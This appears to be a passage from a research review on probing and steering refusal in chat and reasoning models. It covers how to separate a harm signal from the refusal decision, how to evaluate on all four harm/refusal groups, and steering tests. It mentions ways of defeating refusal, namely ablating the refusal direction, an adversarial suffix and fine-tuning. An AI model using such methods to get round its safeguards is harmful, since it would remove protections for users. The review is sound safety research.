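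Chua and colleagues report that the layer scores of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B followed nearly the same curve when plotted against relative depth. This suggests that the relative depth of a layer found in a small model is a sensible starting point for a larger model in the same family. They also applied the method to Qwen2.5 72B. Zhong and Li likewise set their layers by relative depth, at 36%, 62.5% and 75%, which would be layers 12, 20 and 24 in a 32-layer model.

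This work compares directions without checking where the mismatch groups fall, so none of it repeats the central test. Two directions can differ because the tokens differ, even if both track harm. A cosine near zero shows that the model's activations separate the prompts differently at the two positions, but it doesn't show at which position a probe would read refusal.

Cosine similarities are also hard to compare across positions. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many directions the activations vary along using the participation ratio, which equals 10 when the variation is spread evenly over 10 directions and is lower when a few dominate. The ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models at the template token where he reads the decision. At ordinary content tokens, it was above 33 in the three models for which he reports it.

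In such a narrow space, unrelated directions often overlap by accident. At OLMo-3's decision token, 5% of chance comparisons had a cosine similarity above 0.41, so a similarity of 0.3 there would mean little. A test that should have detected moral content at that token also did no better than chance. Low overlap at the final template token is therefore poor evidence that the token lacks a signal.

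Template tokens also differ from one another. In the three models that don't reason first, Reblitz-Richardson reads the token just before the header of the assistant's turn, not the last token of that header. Papers should name the exact token they used, since "end of the prompt" can mean any of several tokens.

### When the model reasons before it answers

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its reply. The final template token still marks the end of the prompt, but the model may not have decided whether to refuse by then.

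In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested this with 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought per prompt and five replies per chain. A judge model scored each reply from 0 for refusal to 1 for full, specific compliance. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, replies would vary as much within one chain as across all five. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

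| Model | Across all replies to a prompt | Within one chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of the fall would occur even if the chain of thought had no influence. Suppose the model gives five replies from each of five chains and, by chance, complies in one of the 25. The standard deviation across all 25 replies is about 0.20. Within chains, it is 0.4 for the chain with the compliant reply and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.08, which is less than half the overall figure. This effect is too small to explain GPT-OSS-20B's fall of over 90%.

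When asked to teach someone identity theft, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused in all ten replies sampled from each of three chains of thought, and complied fully in all ten from each of two others. A probe on the prompt can at best reflect the refusal rate, here about 60%. Estimating that rate requires sampling several chains of thought, because replies from a single chain may all agree.

For this model, the decision often came very early in the reasoning. When Yamaguchi and colleagues made its reasoning begin with "someone is asking me" how to commit identity theft, it refused all 15 times. When it began by trying to figure out how someone might do so, its compliance score averaged 0.98. GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually as it reasoned. Both findings come from 32 prompts per model, chosen because the chain of thought decided the outcome, so they don't show how common such prompts are.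 Consistent outcomes don't prove an early decision either, since a model could reason its way to the same conclusion each time.

Researchers can also apply a probe throughout a model's reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on last-layer activations at the final token of 256 examples, then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the probe's score rose, stayed high through much of the reasoning and dropped abruptly at the template tokens that close it. Models that refuse reliably showed little or no drop.

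Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But their refused examples came from AdvBench and their answered ones from UltraChat, so harm and refusal coincided in the probe's training data. The probe could equally be detecting harm in requests that the model was never going to refuse. In that case, the decision would become readable at the closing template, much as it did at the final template token in Zhao and colleagues' study. Testing the probe on harmless requests that the model refuses would help distinguish these interpretations. If the probe follows harm during the reasoning, these requests should score low until the closing template.

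Cutting the reasoning short reduced the drop and raised the refusal rate, so the reasoning influenced the outcome in these models. This result fits either interpretation of the high scores.

The training examples also determine which decisions a probe can learn. Yamaguchi and colleagues built one refusal direction from the template tokens after the prompt, using only prompts for which at least 80% of the replies clearly refused or clearly complied. This gives clean labels but removes most of the prompts whose outcome depends on the reasoning. They built a second direction from all the tokens of the chain of thought, using only chains whose five replies all refused or all complied. Under this rule, one prompt can supply both a refusing and a complying chain, which gives a pair with the same request. But the chains differ in wording, so a probe could learn to tell "someone is asking me" from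 "I'm trying to figure out" without detecting a decision.

*Beyond a Single Direction* found phrase matching less reliable for labeling responses from reasoning models and used a safety score instead. A judge should normally see only the final reply, because a model can generate reasoning about whether to refuse and then comply.

The choice of token partly determines how early a monitor can give a result. A probe at the end of the prompt can give one before the model starts reasoning, but it can only predict whether the model will refuse. The last token before the reply comes after the whole chain of thought, so it is the natural place to look for the decision itself.

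### Choosing on one part of the data and reporting on another

Trying many positions and reporting only the best one inflates the result. If a probe has learned nothing relevant, its AUROC on 20 harmless prompts the model refused and 20 harmful prompts it complied with will average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The best of 160 independent probes like this would reach about 0.75 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but it grows as the two groups of prompts get smaller.

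The remedy is to make every choice before touching the prompts that supply the reported result.

1. **Split the prompts three ways.** One part is for fitting probes, one for choosing among them and one for the final report. The earlier rules about keeping versions of a request together and holding back whole sources apply here too.
2. **Label once and read everywhere.** The labels come from responses to the normal template, and the same prompts supply the activations at every token and layer. For a reasoning model, the candidates include tokens in the chain of thought and the template that closes it.
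3. **Scan the choosing part.** For each position, calculate how often a refused harmless prompt scores above a complied harmful one. A value near 1 points to refusal and a value near 0 to harm. A value near 0.5 means that the probe follows neither or mixes the two.
4. **Fix the token, layer and threshold.** The rule for picking them should be written down before the scan. The middle of a run of layers with similar values is a safer choice than a single high one, which may be a fluke.
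5. **Score the reporting part once.** The results of the full scan belong in the paper too, so that readers can see whether the chosen position is typical or an exception.

Yamaguchi and colleagues used a simpler split, building directions from 75% of the prompts and holding out 25%. A three-way split needs more data, and refused harmless prompts are often scarce. A researcher with only a dozen of them can take the token and relative depth from a published study of a related model and keep all of them for the final test.

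## Training and scoring the probe on all four groups

A chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so even a carefully collected set of prompts contains few from the mismatch groups (harmful but answered, or harmless but refused). A score pooled over all prompts therefore depends mainly on the two groups in which refusal matches harmfulness. The same imbalance affects training, because an average over all refused prompts is mostly an average over harmful ones.

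### A thousand prompts and two probes

Suppose a model receives 500 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. It refuses 450 of the harmful prompts and answers 50, and it refuses 25 of the harmless prompts and answers 475. One probe detects only whether a prompt is harmful and predicts a refusal for every harmful prompt. Another detects the decision to refuse but is wrong on 10% of the prompts in each group.

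| Measure | Prompts | Harm-only probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, refused harmful | 450 | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy, complied harmful | 50 | 0% | 90% |
| Accuracy, refused harmless | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Accuracy, complied harmless | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy, all prompts | 1,000 | 92.5% | 90% |
| AUROC for refusal, all prompts | 1,000 | 0.926 | 0.90 |
| Average accuracy of the four groups | – | 50% | 90% |

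The harm-only probe has higher accuracy and AUROC, even though it misclassifies every prompt in both mismatch groups. The model's behaviour matches the harm label on 925 of the 1,000 prompts, so a decision probe must misclassify fewer than 7.5% of the prompts to be more accurate than the harm-only probe.

AUROC doesn't help, because it measures how often a probe scores a refused prompt above an answered one, and the harm-only probe does this for most pairs. The 475 refused and 525 answered prompts form 475 × 525 = 249,375 pairs. In 85.7% of them, the refused prompt is harmful and the answered one is harmless, and the harm-only probe orders all of these correctly. It ties on the 13.8% in which both prompts have the same harm label, and gets the remaining 0.5% wrong.

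Averaging accuracy across the four groups reverses the ranking. The harm-only probe gets 50%, no better than guessing, and the decision probe gets 90%. The four separate accuracies still belong in the paper, because a probe that classified three groups perfectly but got only 60% of the refused harmless prompts right would also average 90%.

### What 25 or 50 prompts can establish

If a probe's true accuracy on a group is p and the group has n prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy, that is 12 points for 25 prompts and 8 points for 50. Groups this small are easily large enough to distinguish the two probes in the table, but not to show that a probe at 95% is better than one at 85%. A 5-point margin requires about 140 prompts. The four-group average has a margin of 3.7 points here, nearly all of it from the two small groups.

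Labelling errors also distort scores most in small groups. Suppose the judge that labels the responses is wrong 2% of the time. It will mark about 10 of the 475 answered harmless prompts as refused, adding them to the roughly 25 that the model really did refuse. More than a quarter of the "refused harmless" group is then mislabelled, so a perfect decision probe would score only 72% on it. The same probe would score about 84% on the complied harmful group.

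Real error rates can be higher. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, labelled the responses of 15 open chat models by phrase matching and then audited some of the labels. OLMoE-1B-7B often opened a compliant answer with "As an AI", which phrase matching counted as a refusal. Of 135 replies from three other models that phrase matching had labelled as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in words missing from the phrase list. It is therefore worth reading every response in the two mismatch groups, which total only 75 in the worked example.

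### Comparing refused with complied prompts at the same harm label

The most direct way to keep the probe from scoring well by detecting harm is to compute one AUROC for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones, each comparing prompts the model refused with prompts it answered. The harm-only probe gives every prompt in a class the same score, so it gets 0.5 on both, while the decision probe gets 0.90 on both. This is like scoring matched pairs on their own, but it doesn't require a partner for each prompt, only enough refusals and answers in each class.

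Mishra and colleagues did this on 1,048 prompts, 410 of them harmful. Each model refused 198 to 340 of the harmful prompts and 23 to 123 of the harmless ones. They scored the prompts with Zhao and colleagues' harm detector, rebuilt for each model from 200 prompts in the usual two groups. The table gives the median AUROC over the 15 models.

| What the score has to predict | Final instruction token | Final template token |
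|---|---|---|
| Harm, all prompts | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Refusal, all prompts | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Refusal, harmful prompts only | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Refusal, harmless prompts only | 0.62 | 0.89 |

Over all prompts, the score at either token predicts refusal about as well as it predicts harm, so the pooled figures can't show which one it follows. Within each harm class, where harm can't help distinguish refused from answered prompts, the template-token score still separates them, while the instruction-token score does so much less well. Mishra and colleagues labelled every response using the model's full chat template and used the same prompts for both tokens, so their result supports Zhao and colleagues' contrast between the tokens without the changes of dataset and labels that weakened the original comparison.

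The medians don't show the large differences between models. At the instruction token, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.82 among harmful prompts and 0.87 among harmless ones, and Llama 3 8B scored 0.83 and 0.77. In both models, this token therefore carries more than information about harm.

A probe at the template token should also be compared with a simple baseline, the probability that the model opens its reply with a typical refusal word such as "Sorry". Mishra and colleagues added up this probability for eight openers. Across the models, the sum had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.95 among harmful prompts and 0.78 to 0.97 among harmless ones, about as good as the template-token score. This baseline needs no labelled activations, so a refusal probe at this position should outperform it.

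Few other studies report how well a probe does when harmfulness is held constant. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that a linear probe scored about 0.85 at separating refusals from compliance on 70 harmful prompts that a small Qwen model sometimes refused. No single contrast direction the paper tested scored above 0.73.

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, trained one small neural network to detect unsafe requests and another to predict whether the model would comply. They multiplied the two probabilities to estimate the chance of a harmful response. On Llama 3.1 8B, the product did at least 4 points better than one network trained to predict harmful responses directly. Reading activations a few tokens into the reply improved the compliance predictions but made detection of unsafe requests much worse, as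 we'd expect if the compliance network tracks the model's decision and the other tracks the request.

However, their analysis of the activations covers only three groups, leaving out refused harmless prompts. This omission makes sense for their purpose, because a refused harmless request produces no harmful output. They report that in later layers, the boundary between safe and unsafe requests becomes nearly perpendicular to the boundary between refusals and compliance. But they drew both boundaries on a two-dimensional projection of the activations, and the angle between them may differ in the full space.

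### Differences in severity that the harm label misses

Prompts with the same harm label still vary in how harmful they are. A model tends to refuse the worst of the harmful prompts and the harmless prompts that look most harmful. Suppose the harmful prompts it complies with contain, on average, only 60% as much of the harm vector u as the ones it refuses. Subtracting the complied average from the refused average then gives v + 0.4u, where v is the refusal vector, and a harm probe would score above 0.5 within the harmful class.

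Mishra and colleagues trained a word-count classifier on the same 200 prompts as the harm detector, and it predicted the models' refusals with an AUROC of 0.62 among harmful prompts and 0.58 among harmless ones. Most of the instruction-token score's success within each class could therefore come from text features that make models in general refuse.

To control for this, the researchers compared refused and answered prompts only if the same share of other developers' models had refused them. At the instruction token, the AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.59 for harmful prompts and stayed at 0.62 for harmless ones. In each class, only 6 of the 15 models were still clearly above chance. At the template token, the AUROC fell to 0.76 for harmful prompts and 0.80 for harmless ones, with 14 models above chance in each class. So a good part of the 0.90, but not all of it, came from how readily models in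 general refuse the prompts.

A stricter test compares two models on the same prompts, much as same-request pairs compare one request in two contexts. It uses only the prompts that one model refused and the other answered, and computes the AUROC of model A's score for A's refusals and of model B's score for B's refusals. If both scores depended only on the text, and in the same way, the two AUROCs would sum to 1, because every prompt A refused is one B answered. For example, if A's AUROC were 0.7, B's would be 0.3. Subtracting 1 from the sum gives a statistic that is 0 for such scores and positive when each score tracks its own model's refusals.

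The median over 78 pairs of models was 0.04 at the instruction token and 0.23 at the template token. The models' own probability of opening with a refusal word scored 0.45, which suggests roughly how high a good measure of the decision can score with imperfect labels. The test understates how much of the decision a probe reads, because any part of the decision that the models share cancels out along with the text.

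The text baseline should also be run within the class when the refusals have nothing to do with harm. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied models that either decline a question or make up an answer. All the refusals were on questions about events after the training cutoff, so a classifier could do well on the full set by spotting recent years. On those questions alone, the probe still beat a word-count classifier by 9.6 points, slightly more than its 7.4-point lead on the full set.

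### Why refusal labels alone don't fix the training

Keeping the mismatch groups and labeling every prompt by what the model did improves on the usual recipe, but it changes the probe's direction less than one might expect when the groups are unequal in size.

In the additive model, a prompt's average activation is b, plus u if the prompt is harmful and plus v if the model refuses it. In the worked example, the model refused 90% of the 500 harmful prompts and 5% of the 500 harmless ones, so the two groups average b + u + 0.9v and b + 0.05v. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages is therefore u + 0.85v. Harmful prompts make up 94.7% of the 475 refused prompts and 9.5% of the 525 answered ones, so the difference between the refused and answered averages is v + 0.85u.

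Relabelling swaps the two coefficients, but the resulting direction still contains 85% of the harm vector u. If u is much longer than v at the chosen token, the direction points mostly along u whichever labels the researcher uses.

Adding a few mismatch prompts to the training set has the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues included harmful requests that the model had answered among the examples used to compute their detector's harmful centre. When Mishra and colleagues rebuilt the detector, refusals still made up at least 95% of the harmful examples in 14 of the 15 models, because the models had answered so few harmful requests.

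A fitted classifier can do better than a difference in means because it can learn that harm sometimes appears without refusal, but how much better depends on the scatter in the activations. Suppose u and v are perpendicular and equally long, and the direction is adjusted for how activations vary within each class, as in Schwarz's improved version. If prompts scatter along each vector with a standard deviation of half its length, the adjustment lowers the weight on harm relative to refusal from 0.85 to 0.67. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the length, the weight falls to 0.11. So 75 mismatch prompts are enough to remove most of the harm component only when the scatter is small.

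Mishra and colleagues saw the same effect with harm labels. They trained probes at the final template token on sets they hadn't filtered by the model's behaviour, and measured the two-model statistic on 2,248 reworded requests. For a linear probe, it fell from 0.25 with 100 examples per class to 0.18 with 500 and 0.12 with 2,000. With more prompts on which harm and refusal disagreed, the fitted probe relied less on the decision and more on harm. A score based on class averages stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42 at every size, because averaging doesn't remove a signal that usually accompanies the label. Training a probe at the token where the decision is easiest to find therefore doesn't guarantee that it reads the decision.

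### Giving each group equal weight

Averaging each group first corrects the difference in means. The refused side is then the midpoint of the refused harmful and refused harmless averages, which is b + v + 0.5u, and the complied side is b + 0.5u. Subtracting the complied side from the refused side cancels the harm terms and leaves v.

For a fitted classifier, the researcher multiplies each prompt's contribution to the training error by a weight, chosen so that every group has the same total weight. In the example, each refused harmless prompt gets a weight of 10, each complied harmful prompt gets 5, and each prompt in the two large groups gets a little over 0.5. These weights have little effect if the classifier already fits every training prompt perfectly, because hardly any error is left to reweight. Some error remains if the researcher uses stronger regularisation, which penalises large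 coefficients in the classifier, or draws 25 prompts from each group and discards the rest.

Balancing makes the direction noisier because it gives heavy weight to just 25 prompts. If the scatter is equal in all groups, the balanced difference has twice the random error of the plain refused-minus-complied difference. Cutting every group to 25 prompts instead gives more than three times the error of the plain difference. Researchers who use difference-in-means directions should therefore keep all the prompts and weight them.

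Balancing also matters less where refusal is already the longer vector. Mishra and colleagues built directions from each model's own refused and answered prompts, using either harmful prompts alone or a balance of both classes. At the final template token, both versions scored 0.44 on the two-model statistic, and the usual groups scored 0.42. At the final instruction token, the same scoring method gave 0.05 for the usual groups, 0.13 for harmful prompts alone and 0.15 for the balanced groups. But a single-layer projection built from the usual groups also reached 0.15 there, so changing how the activations were read mattered about as much as balancing the groups.

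### When the two comparisons disagree

One can also compute the refused-minus-complied difference separately for harmful and harmless prompts. In the additive model, both differences equal v, so a probe that reads v should do equally well in both classes. In practice, probe scores often differ between the classes. In Mishra and colleagues' study, probes at the template token scored 0.96 on harmful prompts and 0.82 on harmless ones for Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.77 and 0.87 for Qwen3-32B.

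| AUROC among harmful prompts | AUROC among harmless prompts | What the probe may be reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The decision, or a cause of refusal common to both classes |
| High | Near 0.5 | Severity or type of harm, or a signal that only refusals of harmful requests share |
| Near 0.5 | High | Alarming words, or a signal specific to over-refusal |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Harm, topic or dataset, with no information about the decision |

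Chance and labelling errors are the first explanations to check for the gap, especially when one class contains only 25 refusals. If the gap remains after both checks, a useful next step is to train the probe on one class and test it on the other. If a probe trained on harmful prompts, both those the model refused and those it complied with, also ranks the harmless prompts correctly, it has found something common to both kinds of refusal. If the probe works only on the class it was trained on, the researcher should describe it as predicting refusals of harmful requests or over-refusals, depending on the training class, and not refusal in general.

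Comparing the two directions by cosine similarity is less reliable, because noise alone lowers the similarity. Suppose the true refusal vector is the same in both classes and has length 1, and activations typically lie 3 units from their group average, scattered over many dimensions. With the counts in the worked example, the two estimated directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.78 instead of 1. The researcher can measure this effect by randomly splitting each class in half and comparing the directions from the two halves, though these directions are noisier than those from the full class.

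### Over-refusals inside task clusters

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, argue that over-refusal has its own directions, which depend on the task the user requests. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B with five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, answering questions from a supplied text, rephrasing and decoding ciphers. Refusing to translate an alarming sentence counts as an over-refusal because translation is a legitimate task.

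The prompts clustered by task, which the researchers measured with the silhouette score. If a prompt's average distance is a to its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. The score is 0 when the distances are equal and approaches 1 when clusters are tight and well separated. For tasks, it peaked at 0.45 in layer 12. A prompt with that score would be about 1.8 times as far from the nearest other task as from its own. For the split between refused and answered prompts within a task, the score peaked in a later layer, at only 0.17. The over-refused prompts lay among the answered prompts for the same task, not near the refused harmful ones.

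Maskey and colleagues then compared two difference-in-means directions, both starting from harmless prompts the model complied with. One ran to harmful prompts it refused, and the other to harmless prompts it refused. Their cosine similarity was 0.41 at layer 17, which the researchers interpreted as only partial overlap between the two kinds of refusal.

The four groups suggest another reading. In the additive model, the direction for harmful refusals is u + v and the direction for over-refusals is v, where v is the vector that refusal adds and u is everything that separates the harmful set from the harmless one, including its topics and sources. If u and v are perpendicular, the cosine similarity of the two directions is the length of v divided by the length of u + v. It equals 0.41 when u is about 2.2 times as long as v, even though both kinds of refusal add the same vector. To test whether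 the refusals themselves differ, the direction for harmful refusals should run from harmful prompts the model answered to harmful prompts it refused. Answered harmful prompts should be available, since the model refused only 68% of the harmful prompts in one of the paper's tests.

The groups also contain different mixes of tasks, which adds uncertainty. All 48 over-refusals came from sentiment analysis and translation, compared with only 64 of the 157 harmless prompts the model complied with. A direction computed from the pooled groups therefore partly reflects differences between tasks, although directions computed within each task avoid this.

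Results were less clear in a larger set of twelve tasks and 233 over-refusals, where the cosine similarity was 0.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B. The researchers also measured how much of each set of task directions a single best direction could capture.

| Model | Over-refusal directions | Harmful-refusal directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
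| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

In Llama, over-refusal varies much more between tasks than harmful refusal does. The difference is only slight in the other two models, so Maskey and colleagues describe this part of their finding as established for Llama and weaker for the others.

They also trained a probe to tell over-refusals from harmful refusals, and it was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer. The model refused every prompt in both groups, so the probe can't have been reading whether it would refuse. The groups differed in the harm label and everything that came with it. The researchers warn that the harmful instructions used different words and came from different datasets, and the model has done little processing of the tokens by the first layer. The result is compatible with two distinct kinds of refusal, but a classifier trained only on word counts might separate the groups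 just as well.

### Why over-refusals seem to lie in different places

Zhao and colleagues found that refused harmless prompts were closer to refused harmful ones at the final template token. Maskey and colleagues also used the final token, but found refused harmless prompts inside clusters of answered prompts. The studies differ in three ways that could explain the different results.

Most of Zhao and colleagues' prompts are direct questions and instructions, while each of Maskey and colleagues' tasks repeats a fixed instruction such as "Translate the following sentence". A probe could identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by layer 6. The repeated wording gives the activations a strong task signal that Zhao and colleagues' prompts mostly lack. The harmless groups also differ. XSTest's safe questions are harmless throughout, but Maskey and colleagues' examples of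 over-refusal include a request to translate a question about making chlorine gas at home.

They also looked at different depths. Layer 12, where the task clusters are clearest, is 38% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B. In Mishra and colleagues' models, the template-token score reflected little of each model's own decision before about 40% of the depth and much more in later layers. Zhao and colleagues saw the refusal pattern before that depth in Llama 3, so depth can be only part of the explanation.

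The choice of measure may matter most. Zhao and colleagues' score measures which of two centres an activation is closer to, whereas a silhouette score uses distances over all 4,096 dimensions. Suppose refused and answered prompts are 2 units apart along one direction, with almost no scatter along it, and both groups scatter with a standard deviation of 1 along 100 other directions. A linear probe would separate the groups perfectly, but the silhouette score would be only about 0.01, because two prompts from the same group are typically 14.1 units apart and two from different groups 14.3. Over-refused prompts can therefore fall within their task cluster and still be shifted towards refusal.

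Maskey and colleagues' translation prompts would allow a direct check, since they include 34 harmful refusals, 28 over-refusals and 32 harmless prompts that the model answered. A researcher could compute Zhao and colleagues' two centres from the harmful refusals and the answered prompts, then see which centre the over-refusals are closer to. Since all these prompts share the same task, finding the over-refusals closer to the harmful refusals would suggest that the two studies agree about refusal and differ only in how much the task moves the activations.

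## Testing whether the measured signal changes the model's answer

A probe that predicts refusals in all four groups detects a signal that accompanies the decision, but the model may not use that signal. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and later layers respond to only some of the directions in it, so information can stay in the activations after the model no longer uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this "leftover" information.

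*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a vision model that counts objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. In language models too, removing a grammatical property that probes read well doesn't always hurt performance much, according to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) concludes that many of the features a probe weights heavily indicate a behaviour without causing it.

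Steering directly tests whether the model uses a direction d. The researcher adds α times d to the activations while the model processes a prompt, then checks whether the response changes. Suppose the later layers make refusal more likely as r·h grows, where h is the activation and r is the direction they respond to. Steering changes r·h by α(r·d). If d is perpendicular to r, the chance of refusal stays the same, however well d separates refused prompts from answered ones. If the response changes, the later layers must respond to some component of d, but the test doesn't show what that component represents.

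### Adding and removing a single direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found one difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it made the models refuse harmless Alpaca instructions, and removing it made them answer harmful instructions that they normally refused. The direction therefore affects refusal and isn't just information the model leaves unused. However, the researchers chose it from several candidates partly because it had these effects, so another direction computed from the same data might have weaker ones.

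This result doesn't distinguish harm from refusal. In the additive model, adding the usual direction, u + v, to the average for harmless prompts gives the average for refused harmful prompts. We should expect a refusal there, whether v produces it directly or u produces it by making the request seem harmful.

The content of an induced refusal doesn't settle the question either. When Arditi and colleagues steered Gemma 7B and asked it for three benefits of yoga, it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Steering may have raised the model's estimate of harm, or the model may have started to refuse and then given the usual reason for refusing.

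They also tested the direction when a model answers harmful requests, using one string of tokens they found that got Qwen 1.8B to do so. With the string attached, the requests' activations at the last token were about as similar to the refusal direction as those of harmless requests. With random strings of the same length, the similarity stayed high. The harmful words were still in the prompt, so the direction doesn't simply track their presence. But the string also drew the last token's attention away from the request, so less information about harm may have reached that token.

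### Two directions that both cause refusals

Zhao and colleagues steered harmless requests along their harmfulness and refusal directions separately. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction induced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%, each at its best layer. The two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so their overlap is unlikely to explain why both induce refusals. More likely, the model's judgment of harm feeds into its decision to refuse, so steering either one changes the response. The refusal rates alone would therefore suggest that both are refusal directions.

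Steering with the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harm signal isn't always enough to make a model refuse. A weak steering effect is therefore poor evidence that a direction doesn't represent harm.

Another of their experiments shows even more clearly that a direction can induce refusals even when it wasn't computed from a difference in refusal. After further training had led a model to accept harmful requests, they computed the direction from harmless requests to these newly accepted harmful ones at the final template token. The model answered both groups of requests, yet adding the direction to other harmless requests still induced refusals at a high rate.

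Harm information at that token may be enough to cause refusals. Alternatively, the harmful requests may still have produced much of the old refusal signal, and the training may have changed only how the model responded to it. A result the researchers cite from *COSMIC* gives some support to the second explanation. A direction from refused harmless prompts to refused harmful ones, which also contains no difference in refusal, did not induce refusals effectively.

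### The reply inversion task

For ordinary requests, raising the model's estimate of harm and pushing it directly towards refusal have the same visible result. Zhao and colleagues designed a task, called reply inversion, in which the two interventions should produce opposite answers.

1. Take a request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and put it after the words "User wants to".
2. Ask whether the prompt could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
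3. Record the answer without steering, which should be "No" for a harmless request and "Certainly" for a harmful one.
4. Repeat the question while steering along the harmfulness direction, then along the refusal direction, and see whether the answer flips.

If steering makes a harmless request seem harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly". If it only pushes the model towards refusing, "No" should remain. The main results come from Qwen2:

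| Request | Steering | Answer without steering | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Towards harm | No | Flips to Certainly |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | No | Mostly stays No |
| Harmless | Away from refusal | No | Tends to become Certainly |
| Harmful | Away from harm | Certainly | Flips to No |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Certainly | Mostly stays Certainly |

The first and fourth rows are good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges the request. A preference for affirmative words could explain the flips within this task, but not why the same direction makes a model refuse ordinary harmless requests. The evidence is strongest for Llama 3, which gave consistent results on the inversion task and refused most often under harm steering.

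In Qwen2 and Llama 3, directions taken from the final instruction token flipped the model's answers on harmless requests to "Certainly" more often than directions from the other tokens tested. This is consistent with the prompts clustering by harm at that token.

The kind of harm also affected the result. For harmful requests involving hate, harassment and violence, steering Qwen2 away from harm produced "No" in 100% of cases when the direction came from the same category. A direction from adult content also reached 100%, but one from political campaigning reached only 32%, and the average over all categories reached 52%. A general harm direction can therefore miss much of what the model uses to classify a particular request.

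### A preference for the word "No"

The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because that direction may only make negative words more likely. "No" is similar in tone to "Sorry, I cannot", and a push towards negative replies would explain all three refusal rows. Steering towards refusal would keep the "No" for a harmless request, and steering away from it would keep the "Certainly" for a harmful one.

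The third row fits this explanation particularly well. Steering a harmless request away from refusal tended to produce "Certainly", which in this task means that the request could cause harm. It would be strange for a weaker refusal signal to make a harmless request look more dangerous, but the result makes sense if the steering changed which word the model preferred. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe the refusal direction as encoding mainly surface-level refusal signals.

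They tried several other questions, including whether the prompt encourages wrongdoing, whether it conflicts with ethical standards and, for Llama 3, whether complying would be harmful. Every version used "Certainly" for harm and "No" for its absence, so changing the question couldn't show whether the model was judging harm or favoring one of the words. They also adapted the wording to each model, because the models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

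Changing the answer format would separate them. The next table shows what each kind of steering should do to a harmless request.

| Question and permitted answers | No steering | Steering that raises judged harm | Steering that favours negative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it cause harm? Certainly or No | No | Certainly | No |
| Is it safe? Certainly or No | Certainly | No | No |
| Could it cause harm? A for yes, B for no | B | A | B |
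| Could it cause harm? A for no, B for yes | A | B | A |

The second row directly tests the refusal direction. If the direction doesn't change the model's judgment or make negative words more likely, the answer should stay "Certainly". If the answer becomes "No", the neutral letters show whether the judgment changed or only the choice of word. Having each letter stand for "harmful" equally often keeps a preference for one letter from biasing the result.

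A second weakness of the comparison is that the researchers applied the two directions to different sets of tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every input token, including the question and the template. On Qwen2, the refusal direction had almost no effect when they added it only to the tokens before the question.

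That restricted test is a fairer comparison, and it shows that the two directions act differently at those tokens. But the refusal direction was computed from the template tokens, and the model may not respond to it earlier in the prompt, whatever it represents. A fuller comparison would apply both directions, scaled to the same length, to both sets of tokens.

### Eleven directions with similar effects

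*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* extended the steering test to the 11 kinds of refusal mentioned at the start. Six concern safety, content policy or professional advice. Two concern things the model can't do, such as draw a picture or have human experiences, and two concern requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last is labelled over-refusal, although its direction comes from both the unsafe and the safe prompts in XSTest.

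Each direction came from comparing 32 prompts the model should decline with 32 it should answer. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. Chance can't explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had average similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99.

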